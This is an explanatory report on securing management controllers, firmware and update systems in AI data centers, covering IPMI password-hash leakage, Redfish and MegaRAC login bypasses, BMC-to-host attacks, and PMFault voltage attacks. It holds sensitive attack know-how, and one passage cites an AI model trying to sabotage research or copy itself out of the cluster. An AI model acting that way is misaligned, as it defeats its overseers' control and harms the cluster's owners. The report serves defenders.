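# Security of Management Systems, Firmware and Software Updates in AI Data Centers

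## What manages an AI cluster, and what an attacker could gain from it

An AI cluster is a large group of servers connected by fast networks to train or run AI models as a single machine. Administrators manage these servers mostly remotely, through much smaller computers in the same cabinets. These small computers can switch a server on or off, report its temperature and replace its firmware, which is software that a device stores on its own chip and that runs before or beneath the operating system. Securing this management layer means securing the small computers, the firmware, the network that carries commands to them and the systems that deliver updates. An attacker who controls the layer can control every machine above it, often without being detected by security tools that run inside the operating system.

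### The parts of one rack

A rack is a cabinet of servers, switches and power supplies. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 is a useful example because the company documents its contents in detail. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* describes a liquid-cooled rack that draws up to 142 kilowatts and holds 18 compute trays, which are flat servers with two processors and four accelerators each. Every part in the table below runs its own firmware.

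| Part | Number in the rack | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Processor (CPU) | 36 | Runs the operating system of the host, the main server in each tray |
| Accelerator (GPU) | 72 | Does the arithmetic of AI and holds the model in its own memory |
| Network card | 72 | Carries data between accelerators in different trays and racks |
| Data processing unit (DPU) | 18 | A small computer on a network card, through which storage and outside traffic passes |
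| Accelerator switch tray | 9 | Links all 72 accelerators so that they work as one unit |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | At least one per compute or switch tray | Lets administrators control the tray remotely, even when it is off |
| Management switch | 2 | Connects the management ports of the other parts |
| Power shelf | 8 | Feeds the rack from six power supply units per shelf |
| Cooling unit | Varies | Pumps coolant; Supermicro, a server maker, offers units that sit in the rack or in the row |

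The number of firmware items is much higher than the number of parts. NVIDIA's *Compute Tray Firmware Update Process*, which covers the previous generation, the GB200, lists 33 entries for a single compute tray. Processors, accelerators and network cards account for 12 of them. Two more belong to BMCs, because the board with the accelerators has its own management controller, separate from the tray's main one. Others cover programmable logic chips, and six belong to chips that serve as a root of trust, a component that is assumed to be correct and from which all other checks start. Eighteen such trays have 594 entries in total. NVIDIA publishes separate packages for the rest of the rack, which cover the switch trays, the power supplies and the controllers that manage the power shelves.

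The newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is in full production and keeps the same layout of 72 accelerators and 36 processors. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* puts eight network cards in each compute tray, twice as many as in the GB300. *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a specification from the rack builder GIGABYTE, shows that each tray still has its own slow management port. NVIDIA estimates that a 100-megawatt site holds about 40,000 of these accelerators, which at four per tray means about 10,000 compute trays to manage.

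### How commands arrive, and why code stays

Administrators' commands reach the hardware by two routes. In-band commands go through the host's operating system, where a driver passes them to the device. NVIDIA's update procedure for the GB200 partly relies on this route, because the tray must be running its operating system before the accelerators can take new firmware. Out-of-band commands go to the BMC over a management network, ideally separate from the network that carries the AI work. The BMC acts on the hardware without using the operating system. Administrators send it commands through a standard interface, either the older IPMI or the newer Redfish.

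A compute tray has two levels of power, so the out-of-band route works even when the server is switched off. Primary power feeds the processors and accelerators, while standby power stays on and feeds the BMC and other low-level parts. The two routes are also linked. For the servers that manage the cluster, NVIDIA specifies that the host must be able to discover its BMC's network address from inside the operating system, so a program running on such a host can find the BMC.

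Operators of large AI clusters update trays in bulk. With NVIDIA's cluster software, Base Command Manager, an administrator can send a firmware package to one tray, to a list of trays or to every tray whose name fits a pattern, and can power on a whole category at once. Anyone who steals that administrator's login can do the same.

Malicious code in firmware survives a reinstall of the operating system because the two are stored separately. In a GB300 compute tray, the operating system is on a small removable drive, while firmware is in memory chips on the circuit boards. Reinstalling rewrites only the drive. At the next start, the processor runs the code in the chip first, and that code can alter the new operating system as it loads. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn that such code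 can survive even a replacement of the disk. This is true of code in the chips, but some of the attacks they describe on UEFI, the firmware that starts the processor, hide in a special partition of the drive, and replacing the drive removes those. Cleaning a chip requires rewriting it through a route that the malicious code does not control. If an infected BMC performs its own update, it could report success and change nothing.

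### Hashes and signatures

Nearly every defense against such code relies on hashes and digital signatures. A hash function takes data of any length and returns a number of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the common function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, and a tiny change to the input gives one that looks unrelated. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Computing a hash is quick, but finding a second file with the same hash as a given one would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts by brute force, far more than any computer could make. An operator who knows the right hash can therefore check a firmware file of any size by computing its hash and comparing 64 hexadecimal characters. The operator must get the right hash from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who can swap the file on a download server can often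 swap the hash listed beside it.

A digital signature deals with that difficulty through a pair of keys. The supplier keeps the signing key secret and builds the matching public key into every device. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the signing key is 7. Suppose the hash of a firmware file, shortened for this example, is 4. The supplier computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and publishes the remainder, 16, as the signature. The device computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. This matches the hash it computed from the file, so it accepts the file. If an attacker alters the file and the hash becomes 5, the device still gets 4 from the signature and rejects the file. To forge a new signature, the attacker needs the signing key, 7, which anyone can derive here by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. The numbers to be factored in real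 RSA keys often have more than 900 digits, and nobody is known to have factored one of that size.

A valid signature shows that someone with the signing key approved these exact bytes. It doesn't show that the code is free of flaws, and an old version with a known vulnerability has a signature as valid as the newest version's. NVIDIA's firmware packages have "prod-signed" in their file names, but only the signature check inside the device provides protection.

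### What an attacker could want

The target that gets the most attention is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever holds them can run the model without the owner's restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would need only the computing power to run the copy and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights might reveal. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and RAND treats that size as an advantage for the defender.

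Inside a rack, the size of the weights gives only limited protection against theft. A terabyte can leave through a management port of one gigabit per second, the slowest connection on the tray, in a little over two hours, and through a DPU running at 400 gigabits per second in about 20 seconds. The most useful parts to a thief are the accelerators, which hold the weights during use, the processors that load them, and the DPU, which carries traffic out. A BMC does not normally handle the weights, but an attacker who controls one may be able to restart the host with different software. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) finds that current accelerators do not fully protect their contents. On NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, the isolation of accelerator memory depends on a protected area in the adjacent processor, and suppliers' threat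 models exclude physical attacks.

To corrupt a training run unnoticed, an attacker needs the wrong results to look like ordinary hardware faults. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware failures in large AI data centers occur daily and sometimes hourly, and defective chips that pass factory tests can return wrong answers without any error message. Malicious firmware in the accelerators could imitate such a chip, and malicious firmware in the network cards or switches could alter results in transit. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research in which attackers disturbed an accelerator's memory and badly reduced a model's accuracy. That experiment attacked memory cells, not firmware, so it supports only the claim that corrupted bits in an accelerator can spoil a model.

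Disabling machines is easier. A BMC can cut power to its tray, and an attacker who controls the power shelves or cooling can stop a whole rack. The attacker doesn't need to reach many machines, because the failure of a single one can halt a training run of several weeks. A tray that the attacker switches off is running again within minutes, but one with corrupted firmware may need new parts.

The BMC is a natural target for an attacker who wants lasting access. It always has power, it has its own network connection, and security software on the host does not inspect it. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* warns that a compromised BMC can give stealthy access to an entire fleet. States have long wanted such access. RAND cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies planned to place millions of implants, meaning malicious code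 or hardware that gives lasting access. Such an implant is useful even to an attacker who has not yet decided whether to use it for theft or sabotage.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* likewise treats theft, sabotage of training and exploitation of firmware as threats of national importance. Thiergart and colleagues add a more unusual attacker, an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the cluster. They expect the defenses against such a model to overlap heavily with those against state attackers.

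Ordinary data centers face most of these threats too, but an AI cluster depends more heavily on a few companies. In the racks described above, NVIDIA designs the processors, accelerators, network cards and switches, so one mistake by the company or one stolen signing key can affect all of them at once. Guo and Tomlinson call the hardware supply chain concentrated and poorly secured, and blame intense demand that has shortened development cycles, though they give no market shares. The hardware is also uniform, so an attack that works on one compute tray should work on its 17 neighbors and on thousands more in the data center. Uniformity also helps defenders detect tampering, because identical trays should report identical firmware and a mismatch is easy to spot, provided the report hasn't been falsified.

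Firmware updates also interrupt work. In NVIDIA's sample session, updating one BMC takes 13 minutes. The operator must then shut the tray down, cut its standby power, and repeat the same steps with a second package for the processors and accelerators. During a long training run, operators have a strong reason to postpone updates, which leaves known flaws unpatched.

### The NIST draft

AI data centers still lack established security standards, according to Guo and Tomlinson. Their NIST draft, SP 800-239, published on July 27, 2026, is meant as groundwork for one. It divides a data center's computing environment into four zones. Users and administrators log in through the access zone, which also receives requests to AI models. The computing zone holds the accelerators, and the data storage zone holds training data and models. The management zone contains the servers that configure, schedule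 and monitor everything else, and the BMCs connect to it over out-of-band networks. An intruder in the management zone can therefore reach every BMC in the building over those networks.

The draft ranks attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to an AI data center. It lists leaked credentials, insecure remote interfaces, memory errors and attacks that move from the controller to the host as threats involving BMCs. Guo and Tomlinson identify two ways to attack UEFI: compromising the BMC or renting a whole physical server. The rental route deserves more attention than the draft gives it, because a customer could leave malicious code on a server that the next customer rents. The draft recommends a hardware root of trust and the principle of trusting no user or device by default, but it doesn't explain how to isolate a management network or authenticate an update.

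It also leaves out the site perimeter, the building, the staff, the supply chain (apart from a short list of threats) and the operational technology, meaning the control systems that run a building's power and cooling. NIST assigns all of these to a related initiative. This is a large omission for this subject because power and cooling equipment offers one of the shortest routes to disabling a cluster.

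Guo and Tomlinson's draft is voluntary for private companies. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, cautions that earlier NIST guidance also began as voluntary and ended up in federal contracts. Public comments closed on September 25, and no revision appears to have followed by early December 2026, since the draft's publication history lists only the July version.

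### RAND's five security levels

NIST describes threats but does not grade attackers. People in the field mostly grade them using the scale from RAND's 2024 report, which defines each security level (SL) by the strongest attacker a system can probably stop. The right-hand column lists some measures RAND suggests for hardware and suppliers.

| Level | Attacker | Among the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Devices with a root of trust that block malicious code |
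| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Review of suppliers' security; an inventory of every network device |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Frequent comparison of systems with a known-good configuration; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Code audits for hardware; output limits that hardware enforces; four layers |
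| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source; mathematical verification of key components; eight layers |

Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as having the equivalent of 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge, several years to work, and up to $1 billion to spend.

RAND's security levels address the theft of model weights, not sabotage, so a cluster that meets SL4 could still be easy to switch off. Thiergart and colleagues extend the goal to the integrity and availability of models, and RAND has since developed parallel levels for algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI progress.

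The upper levels are also the least settled. Some experts RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* still places the best current practice at leading AI companies below it. The task force behind the SL5 standard wants the level to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its members urge AI companies to press accelerator makers for hardware security features now, because these take years to develop and buyers cannot add them afterward.

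## Baseboard management controllers and how they are broken into

A BMC is a complete computer inside the server it manages. It has its own processor, memory and flash chip, runs its own operating system (usually a small version of Linux) and keeps its own list of user accounts. It starts as soon as the server receives mains power, before any of the host's firmware runs.

HD Moore of runZero, which makes network inventory software, has published research on these controllers since 2013. According to *Lights Out*, his slides for a security conference in August 2026, a single login gives access to the host's keyboard, screen and mouse, its text console, its power switch and its firmware updates. Whoever logs in can also choose what the host starts from, because a BMC can present a disk image to the host as if it were a plugged-in USB drive.

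A BMC connects to the network through either a dedicated port or a port it shares with the host. A dedicated port has its own cable and its own place on the management network. With a shared port, the host's network card separates incoming traffic for the BMC from traffic for the host. The firewall rules for that cable were usually written for the server, so the BMC can be reachable from places its owner never intended. The board's designer makes the initial choice, but on many servers an IPMI command can switch the BMC from one mode to the other.

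Inside the server, several more links join the BMC to the host. Neither computer checks the other's identity on them.

| Link | Direction | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| System interface | Host to BMC | Adding BMC accounts, setting passwords, replacing BMC firmware |
| Memory bridges in some BMC chips | Host to BMC | Reading and writing all of the BMC's memory, if the firmware leaves the bridges on |
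| Virtual keyboard and disks | BMC to host | Typing at the console, starting the host from a chosen disk |
| Direct memory access | BMC to host | Reading and writing part of the host's memory, on some models |

### Three positions of attack

An attacker can attack the BMC's login services from any machine that can send network traffic to it. To get in, the attacker needs a valid password or a flaw in the login.

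An attacker who already has full control of the host's operating system can send commands to the BMC through the system interface. This interface has no login, so OpenBMC, a widely used open-source BMC firmware, runs every command that arrives through it with administrator rights. A malicious program on the host can create a BMC account for itself and later use it over the network. HPE's iLO controller has a similar link that logs the host in automatically, which HPE ships as a feature. This matters most to companies that rent out whole servers, because every customer has full control of a host. OpenBMC includes a filter that limits these commands, but the operator has to turn it on. Moore reports that rental companies disable the channel between the host and the BMC, and advises other operators to do the same.

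The best-known flaw of this kind is Pantsdown (CVE-2019-6260 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities). ASPEED, whose chips run many BMCs, built four bridges between the host and the BMC's memory into its AST2400 and AST2500 chips and left them on by default. A program with full control of the host could use them to read the BMC's secrets or rewrite its firmware without logging in. The firmware can switch each bridge off, but every server maker had to know about the bridges and remember to do this. Affected parts continued to ship for years after the flaw became public in January 2019. In a companion talk, Moore says the newer AST2600 also ships with the bridges on, and warns that software can later undo some of the protective settings. Pantsdown has been demonstrated, but Moore's timeline of real attacks on BMCs does not include it.

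The remaining position for an attacker is on the internal management bus, which connects the BMC to network cards, power supplies and other components. The BMC requests a description from each component and processes the reply without authenticating the component. The reply includes its own lengths and counts, and if the BMC code doesn't check them, a false length can make it write past the end of its memory buffer. The false length could come from a counterfeit part, a second-hand board or a genuine network card with malicious firmware. Moore found such errors in the code that reads these replies, including code that runs before the BMC checks the signature on a component's firmware. He does not cite any real attack from this position, but it deserves attention in AI clusters because each compute tray holds many components with their own firmware.

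### Why an IPMI login leaks a password hash

IPMI 2.0 dates from 2004. Its four-step login relies on an HMAC, a hash computed from a message and a secret key. Only someone with the key can produce the HMAC.

1. The client asks to open a session, and the two sides agree on algorithms and exchange session numbers.
2. The client sends a username and a random number.
3. The BMC looks up that user's password. It replies with its own random number and an HMAC whose key is the password.
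4. The client checks this value, then sends an HMAC of its own to prove that it also knows the password.

The value in step 3 is

code = HMAC(password; session numbers, random numbers, BMC identifier, role, username).

Step 3 is meant to let the BMC prove its identity, so that an impostor cannot pose as the server. But the password is the only secret the two sides share, and in this design whichever side goes first gives the other a code to test password guesses against. The standard makes the BMC go first, and anyone can act as the client. The client knows every input to the formula except the password, so an attacker can stop after step 3 and compute the code for one candidate password after another on separate hardware, looking for a match. These guesses produce no failed logins on the BMC that would trigger an account lockout or an alarm.

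Security researcher Dan Farmer published this weakness in 2013, and it was assigned the identifier CVE-2013-4786. A supplier cannot patch it and still follow the IPMI 2.0 standard. Other password protocols avoid the problem, but IPMI 2.0 does not use any of them.

The same formula also forces BMCs to store passwords less securely. Most systems keep only a one-way hash of each password, but a BMC needs the original to compute the HMAC, so it must store the password in recoverable form. The damage from a leak depends on where the decryption key is kept. Supermicro compiles a single key into its firmware, so anyone with the public firmware file can decrypt a password database exported from any BMC that uses that key. Lenovo keeps a separate key for each board in a protected chip.

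An attacker usually needs a valid username as well, though factory names such as "ADMIN" and "Administrator" are easy to guess. NVIDIA researchers showed that an attacker may also be able to work out an unusual name from the BMC's response times. The firmware they tested compared usernames one character at a time and stopped at the first mismatch, so a slightly slower reply meant that more of the name was correct.

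### How long guessing takes

The time needed to guess a password depends on the number of possible passwords and the guessing speed. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports an estimate by the security company Lava that eight graphics processors could try every Supermicro factory password in about an hour. These passwords are ten capital letters long, so there are 26¹⁰, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴, possibilities. Trying them all in an hour requires roughly 4 × 10¹⁰ guesses per second.

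| Password | Candidates | Time to try all of them at 4 × 10¹⁰ per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 digits (some HPE factory passwords) | 10⁸ | 0.0025 seconds |
| 8 characters from 34 symbols (other HPE factory passwords) | 34⁸ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹² | 45 seconds |
| 10 capital letters (recent Supermicro factory passwords) | 26¹⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1 hour |
| 16 capital letters, chosen at random | 26¹⁶ ≈ 4.4 × 10²² | About 35,000 years |

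On average, an attacker finds the password halfway through the search. The calculation roughly matches a real test, in which Lava's eight-processor server tried every password in the HPE format in 32 seconds. A long random password therefore defeats this attack, even though the BMC still sends out the hash.

Factory passwords used to be much worse. Of the seven major BMC brands whose default logins Moore listed (Rapid7, 2013), only HP set a different password on each machine. Supermicro stopped using "ADMIN" as a shared password in November 2019, after California passed a law against shared defaults. A unique password on each machine's sticker protects the rest of the fleet when one sticker leaks, but it gives little protection against guessing if the passwords are short and their format is public.

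Many operators never change the factory password. In data from company networks, Moore recovered it for 694 HPE controllers at 84 organizations. Among the 7,816 iLO 4 controllers that gave out an administrator's hash, 669 (8.6%) still used it. Moore searched only the eight-digit format, not the 34-symbol one, so his lower counts for newer generations (one of 4,185 on iLO 5 and none of 2,342 on iLO 6) are weak evidence that their operators change the password. Of the 694 controllers, 269 ran the last firmware HPE released for iLO 4, so their owners had kept the firmware current without changing the password printed on the sticker.

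### What the scans found

On May 6, 2026, Lava searched for BMCs on the public internet using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The results, published in July, showed that 36,872 controllers answered IPMI requests and that 24,650 of them (66.9%) returned at least one password hash before login. Supermicro made more than half of the responding controllers. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces* that new controllers kept appearing during the study.

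BTW Media points out that a leaked hash is still several steps from a break-in. Lava matched a weak password for 6,240 controllers that accepted an empty username, and a common password for 2,340 with a named account. It also recovered the factory passwords of two current Supermicro servers at a US company that rents out GPU servers and allows such testing. The researchers did not log in, and the company closed the exposure. Two machines are too few to support a claim about AI data centers in general, but they show that the problem can affect companies that rent out AI hardware.

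A password recovered through IPMI can also give access to newer services, because IPMI, Redfish and the BMC's web page often share one set of accounts (Plumb, 2026, *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*). Supermicro told Lava that it would consider longer factory passwords on future hardware, and repeated its advice to change the default password during setup.

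Moore's internet scan produced similar results. Of 126,151 addresses that responded, 40,634 answered IPMI requests, and 24,129 of those (59.4%) returned a hash. The two scans are not fully independent, because Moore also drew his targets from Shodan. He classified 27,796 of the 126,151 addresses (22%) as decoys that imitate real devices to attract attackers. If Lava's count includes decoys, fewer real controllers are at risk than Lava reported.

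Moore also measured two other IPMI weaknesses from 2013, both of which operators can switch off. One is "cipher zero", a mode that lets anyone log in with a valid username and no password. US-CERT warned in *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)* (July 2013) that many devices had it on by default. Moore could complete such a session on only 697 of the 40,634 controllers (1.7%). The other weakness, login with an empty username, still worked on 7,614 of them (18.7%).

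IPMI remains a problem because organizations have kept it running. *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC*, a 2018 conference paper, described a consensus after Farmer's work that it was better to stop using the protocol than to fix it. Eight years later, 72,996 (56%) of the 130,448 devices in Moore's sample from company networks still responded to IPMI requests.

### Moore's search for new flaws

Between 2013 and 2026, by Moore's count, researchers published only one new flaw in the IPMI login itself. His project used AI models to look for more. The team collected 282 firmware versions from 40 suppliers, unpacked them and turned the machine code back into something close to source code. Several language models then read the same files, and the team used agreement between them to filter out mistakes. The team tested each promising lead in an emulator and, where possible, on one of nine physical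 servers. The work used 38 billion tokens, the units of text that a model reads or writes, in about a month. Half of the tokens were used to measure how common the flaws were, and only 6% to develop exploits.

In one test, eight models examined a piece of HPE's IPMI code in which the team already knew of 12 issues. All eight models found six of the issues, but only one model found each of two others. Agreement between models is therefore a good way to filter out false alarms but a poor way to judge what they have missed. False alarms were common; the project recorded 396 failed experiments.

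It ended with 123 confirmed findings, of which Moore rated 9 critical and 14 high. Most of the findings require a valid login. More seriously, four attack chains on three suppliers' products let an attacker with no login gain administrator rights.

Several of these flaws occur because the BMC does not correctly track how far each login has progressed. It should accept commands only after the user has proved knowledge of the password. Some BMCs accept messages in the wrong order, so the password check never runs or runs against a fixed value. Others negotiate encryption during the login but then carry out unencrypted commands. Moore found the encryption mistake in three suppliers' separate implementations, which suggests that the standard is easy to implement incorrectly. Ordinary testing tends to miss such errors because legitimate clients always send messages in the right order.

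The new flaws greatly increased the number of devices that an attacker could take over without any credential. Moore counted these devices first with only the previously known flaws and then with the new ones added. The table covers all out-of-band devices, including BMCs, serial console servers and remotely controlled power strips. On company networks, nearly all out-of-band devices were BMCs.

| Devices | Internet, out of 125,430 | Company networks, out of 130,448 |
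|---|---|---|
| Open without a credential, known flaws only | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Open without a credential, new flaws added | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
| Gave out a password hash | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

The internet percentages are probably too low, because Moore counts decoys in the total. If decoys make up 22% of these devices too, removing them would raise the 22.9% to about 29%, almost the same as on company networks. The increase also depends on what counts as open. In the companion talk, Moore includes default and weak passwords, and the share then rises from 8% to 21% on the internet and from 12% to 30% on company networks. By that measure, the new flaws made the share about two and a half times as large, instead of eleven times on the internet and three and a half times on company networks. In both talks, the current share is between a fifth and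 a third.

The company-network figures are more relevant to AI clusters, since a well-run cluster should not appear in an internet scan. However, they come from an anonymized sample of company inventories, and Moore does not report separate figures for AI hardware. He lists NVIDIA, Supermicro, Dell and the largest cloud operators among the companies that build on OpenBMC. On September 15, todb (2026) announced in *Lights Out* critical login-bypass and privilege flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI code, which are among the first flaws that runZero made public.

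runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists products from HPE, Dell, Supermicro, AMI, Fujitsu and others as affected by further flaws, but runZero is withholding the technical details until suppliers have had time to respond. *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* (todb, 2026) describes a flaw in Lenovo's BMC that the project's team found independently but that already had a CVE number from 2024.

### Redfish and CVE-2024-54085

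Redfish carries commands over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that ordinary websites use. Its login does not give strangers a password hash, and Moore recommends using it with IPMI switched off. But Redfish is larger and more complicated than IPMI. It also responded on 84,765 of the 126,151 internet addresses in his scan, more than twice as many as IPMI did.

The most serious known Redfish flaw was in MegaRAC, BMC firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. MegaRAC requires a login for Redfish requests from the management network but accepts certain requests from the host without one. Host requests arrive over an internal link called the Redfish Host Interface. To tell the two sources apart, the code relied on an HTTP header, a line of text at the start of a web request. Because the sender can write any header, an attacker on the network could make a request look as if it came from the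 host and bypass the login.

Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* disclosed the flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in March 2025. Its severity was scored 10 out of 10. According to *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* (Goodin, 2025), an attacker could use it to create an administrator account without logging in. The lesson for developers is to base trust in a request on something the sender cannot forge, such as the physical connection it arrived on.

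NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists MegaRAC 12 before version 12.7 and MegaRAC 13 before version 13.5 as affected. It also lists nine NetApp products, which shows how one firmware supplier's mistake spreads to other companies' equipment. Each of those companies must then issue its own update, which slows the repair.

This was the third group of MegaRAC flaws that Eclypsium had published in under three years. The 2022 group included a way to run code through Redfish and a default password that gave full rights. Eclypsium's *Lights Out Forever* (2023) described flaws that an attacker could use from the network or from a compromised host. Other suppliers make similar mistakes. Network World's *Cisco fixes critical IMC auth bypass present in many products* (2026) reports that Cisco's BMC handled password changes incorrectly, which let an attacker gain administrator rights through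 web requests without logging in.

### From the BMC to the host

Control of a BMC matters mainly because of what it lets an attacker do to the host. NVIDIA's security researchers, who first presented their work in 2023, tested the whole route to the host on AMI firmware. Without source code, they found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine.

One flaw could be exploited without logging in. During a login attempt, the firmware copied the user's input into a fixed amount of memory without checking its length. Input that was too long overwrote neighboring memory, which let the researchers run their own code on the BMC. Errors like this have been common for decades, and modern operating systems have several defenses that make them hard to exploit, such as loading programs at unpredictable addresses and refusing to run code from memory meant for data. The BMC firmware had none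 of the standard defenses, and the researchers describe the exploit as not difficult.

Other flaws required a login but let an attacker who had one gain much more access. The firmware encrypted its user database but stored the keys next to it, so the team could recover every account. One function also let a logged-in user read and change the IPMI program's memory.

The team then used the BMC's virtual keyboard to change the host's start-up options and reach its operating system without a password. Secure boot, a start-up process in which each stage runs the next only if its signature is valid, was off on that machine. Turning it on would not have been enough, because the BMC could write directly to the chip that stores the host's start-up settings, and the researchers confirmed that they could disable secure boot that way. AMI has since fixed the flaws.

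Some BMCs can also read the host's memory while the host is running. On HPE's iLO 4, the BMC has a 16-megabyte window into that memory, and software on the host cannot detect its use. In 2019, researchers at Airbus used this window to recover encryption keys from a computer that the NotPetya malware had locked. An attacker with the same access could read anything in the host's memory, possibly including model weights on their way to the accelerators. It is less certain that this would work on the ASPEED chips that many other servers use. Moore describes his work on them as unfinished, and a host feature that restricts which memory other devices can reach may block the attempt.

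Sabotage may not require administrator rights. Firmware from six suppliers includes IPMI commands for AMD-based servers that can lower the processor's power limit or slow its memory, and lists them as available to ordinary users. Moore read these permissions from the firmware and cautions that the devices may enforce stricter rules in practice.

### Attacks on record

Few attacks on BMCs have been confirmed. Moore's timeline begins with CVE-2017-12542, a flaw in HPE's iLO that he calls the most exploited iLO bug, and with JungleSec, ransomware that infected victims through their BMCs in 2018.

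In 2021, the security company Amnpardaz found an implant called iLOBleed in HP's iLO 4 firmware. It had been in place since about 2020 and could wipe the host's disks on command. When an administrator tried to upgrade the firmware, iLOBleed faked the upgrade and stayed in place. An operator who suspects that a BMC is compromised therefore needs evidence from another component. Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* describes a campaign against HP servers, apparently this one, in which the attackers used a flaw that HP had patched four years earlier, but the victims had not installed the patch. The article also covers newer flaws in how Supermicro BMCs check firmware signatures, which could make an implant even harder to remove.

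On June 25, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added CVE-2024-54085 to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, and set a July 16 deadline for action. It was the first BMC flaw on the list. Eclypsium said at the time that it had no evidence pointing to a particular group or country. The number of victims and what the attackers did after exploiting the flaw remain unknown.

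The Lava scan also found an iLO 4 controller whose login page displayed a ransom note demanding 0.3 bitcoin for the server's data. Someone had clearly gained enough access to change the page, but nobody has confirmed that the data was encrypted. According to Techzine, the researchers say the note does not prove large-scale exploitation.

None of these accounts mentions an AI cluster as a victim or the theft of model weights, and Moore cites no attacks that used the new flaws he describes. But the small number of reported attacks is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because many organizations do not monitor these controllers, and iLOBleed went unnoticed for about a year.

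## Rack power, cooling and cluster-management software

A BMC controls one server or tray, but each system in the table below controls a rack, a hall or the whole cluster, so a single false command can affect many machines at once.

| System | Normal job | What a false command can do |
|---|---|---|
| Power shelf | Converts the building's supply into direct current for a rack | Shut down the rack, if it reaches enough of the shelves |
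| Power distribution unit (PDU) | Divides power among racks or machines, often through outlets that staff can switch remotely | Cut power, or switch it on and off repeatedly |
| Uninterruptible power supply (UPS) | Supplies power from batteries when the grid fails | Turn off everything connected to it |
| Coolant distribution unit (CDU) | Pumps coolant through the racks and passes the heat to the building's water | Stop or slow the pumps |
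| Building management system | Adjusts cooling and ventilation, and monitors generators and fire protection | Let a whole hall overheat, or hide the alarm |
| Data center infrastructure management (DCIM) software | Gathers readings from power and cooling equipment and, in some products, changes its settings | Change many settings at once, or show staff false readings |
| Fabric manager | Sets up the routes and divisions of the network between accelerators | Cut links, slow traffic or connect customers who should be separate |
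| Provisioning server | Installs operating systems on new or wiped machines | Install a malicious operating system |
| Fleet-management software | Configures, updates and restarts servers, often through their BMCs | Replace the firmware or settings of every server it manages |

An attacker often needs no password to send commands to power and cooling equipment. *State of CPS Security*, a July 2026 survey by Claroty, which sells security products for such equipment, covers more than 750,000 devices in large data centers. It found that 86% of UPSs and 88% of building management systems communicate over insecure protocols, mainly Modbus and BACnet. Modbus cannot authenticate the sender, so a device carries out any well-formed command that reaches it.

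Few of these devices are directly on the internet. Claroty found 14 of 6,486 PDUs and one of 3,695 cooling systems exposed. But 41% of the PDUs and 33% of the cooling systems were one step away from an internet-connected system, which gives an attacker a possible route to them but doesn't mean that anyone has broken in.

### PMFault: from the BMC to a destroyed processor

Components inside the server also accept commands without authenticating them. A voltage regulator on the motherboard powers the processor, which normally sets its own voltage over a private link to the regulator. Many server regulators also connect to the Power Management Bus (PMBus), and a setting sent over it can override the processor's. *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) showed that an attacker can control the voltage through a BMC connected to that bus.

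They studied a Supermicro X11SSL-CF motherboard, which ships with the regulator connected to a bus that the BMC and the processor share. An attacker with full control of the host's operating system could reach the BMC without a password, through the system interface described in the previous section. The attacker could then reach the regulator either by having the BMC pass raw messages to it over the bus or by installing modified BMC firmware, since nothing checked for a valid signature. An attacker on the management network with a valid BMC login could use the same two routes. Neither attack required physical access to the machine.

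Chen and Oswald tested an Intel Xeon E3-1220 v6, an entry-level processor with a maximum of 1.52 volts. They turned off the regulator's protection against excess current and raised the voltage to about 2.84 volts for roughly a millisecond. Two such pulses permanently destroyed the processor. The researchers destroyed a second chip of the same model in the same way and then stopped, partly because of the cost. The experiments prove that software can cause this damage, but they do not show how many other models are at risk, and they did not include AI accelerators.

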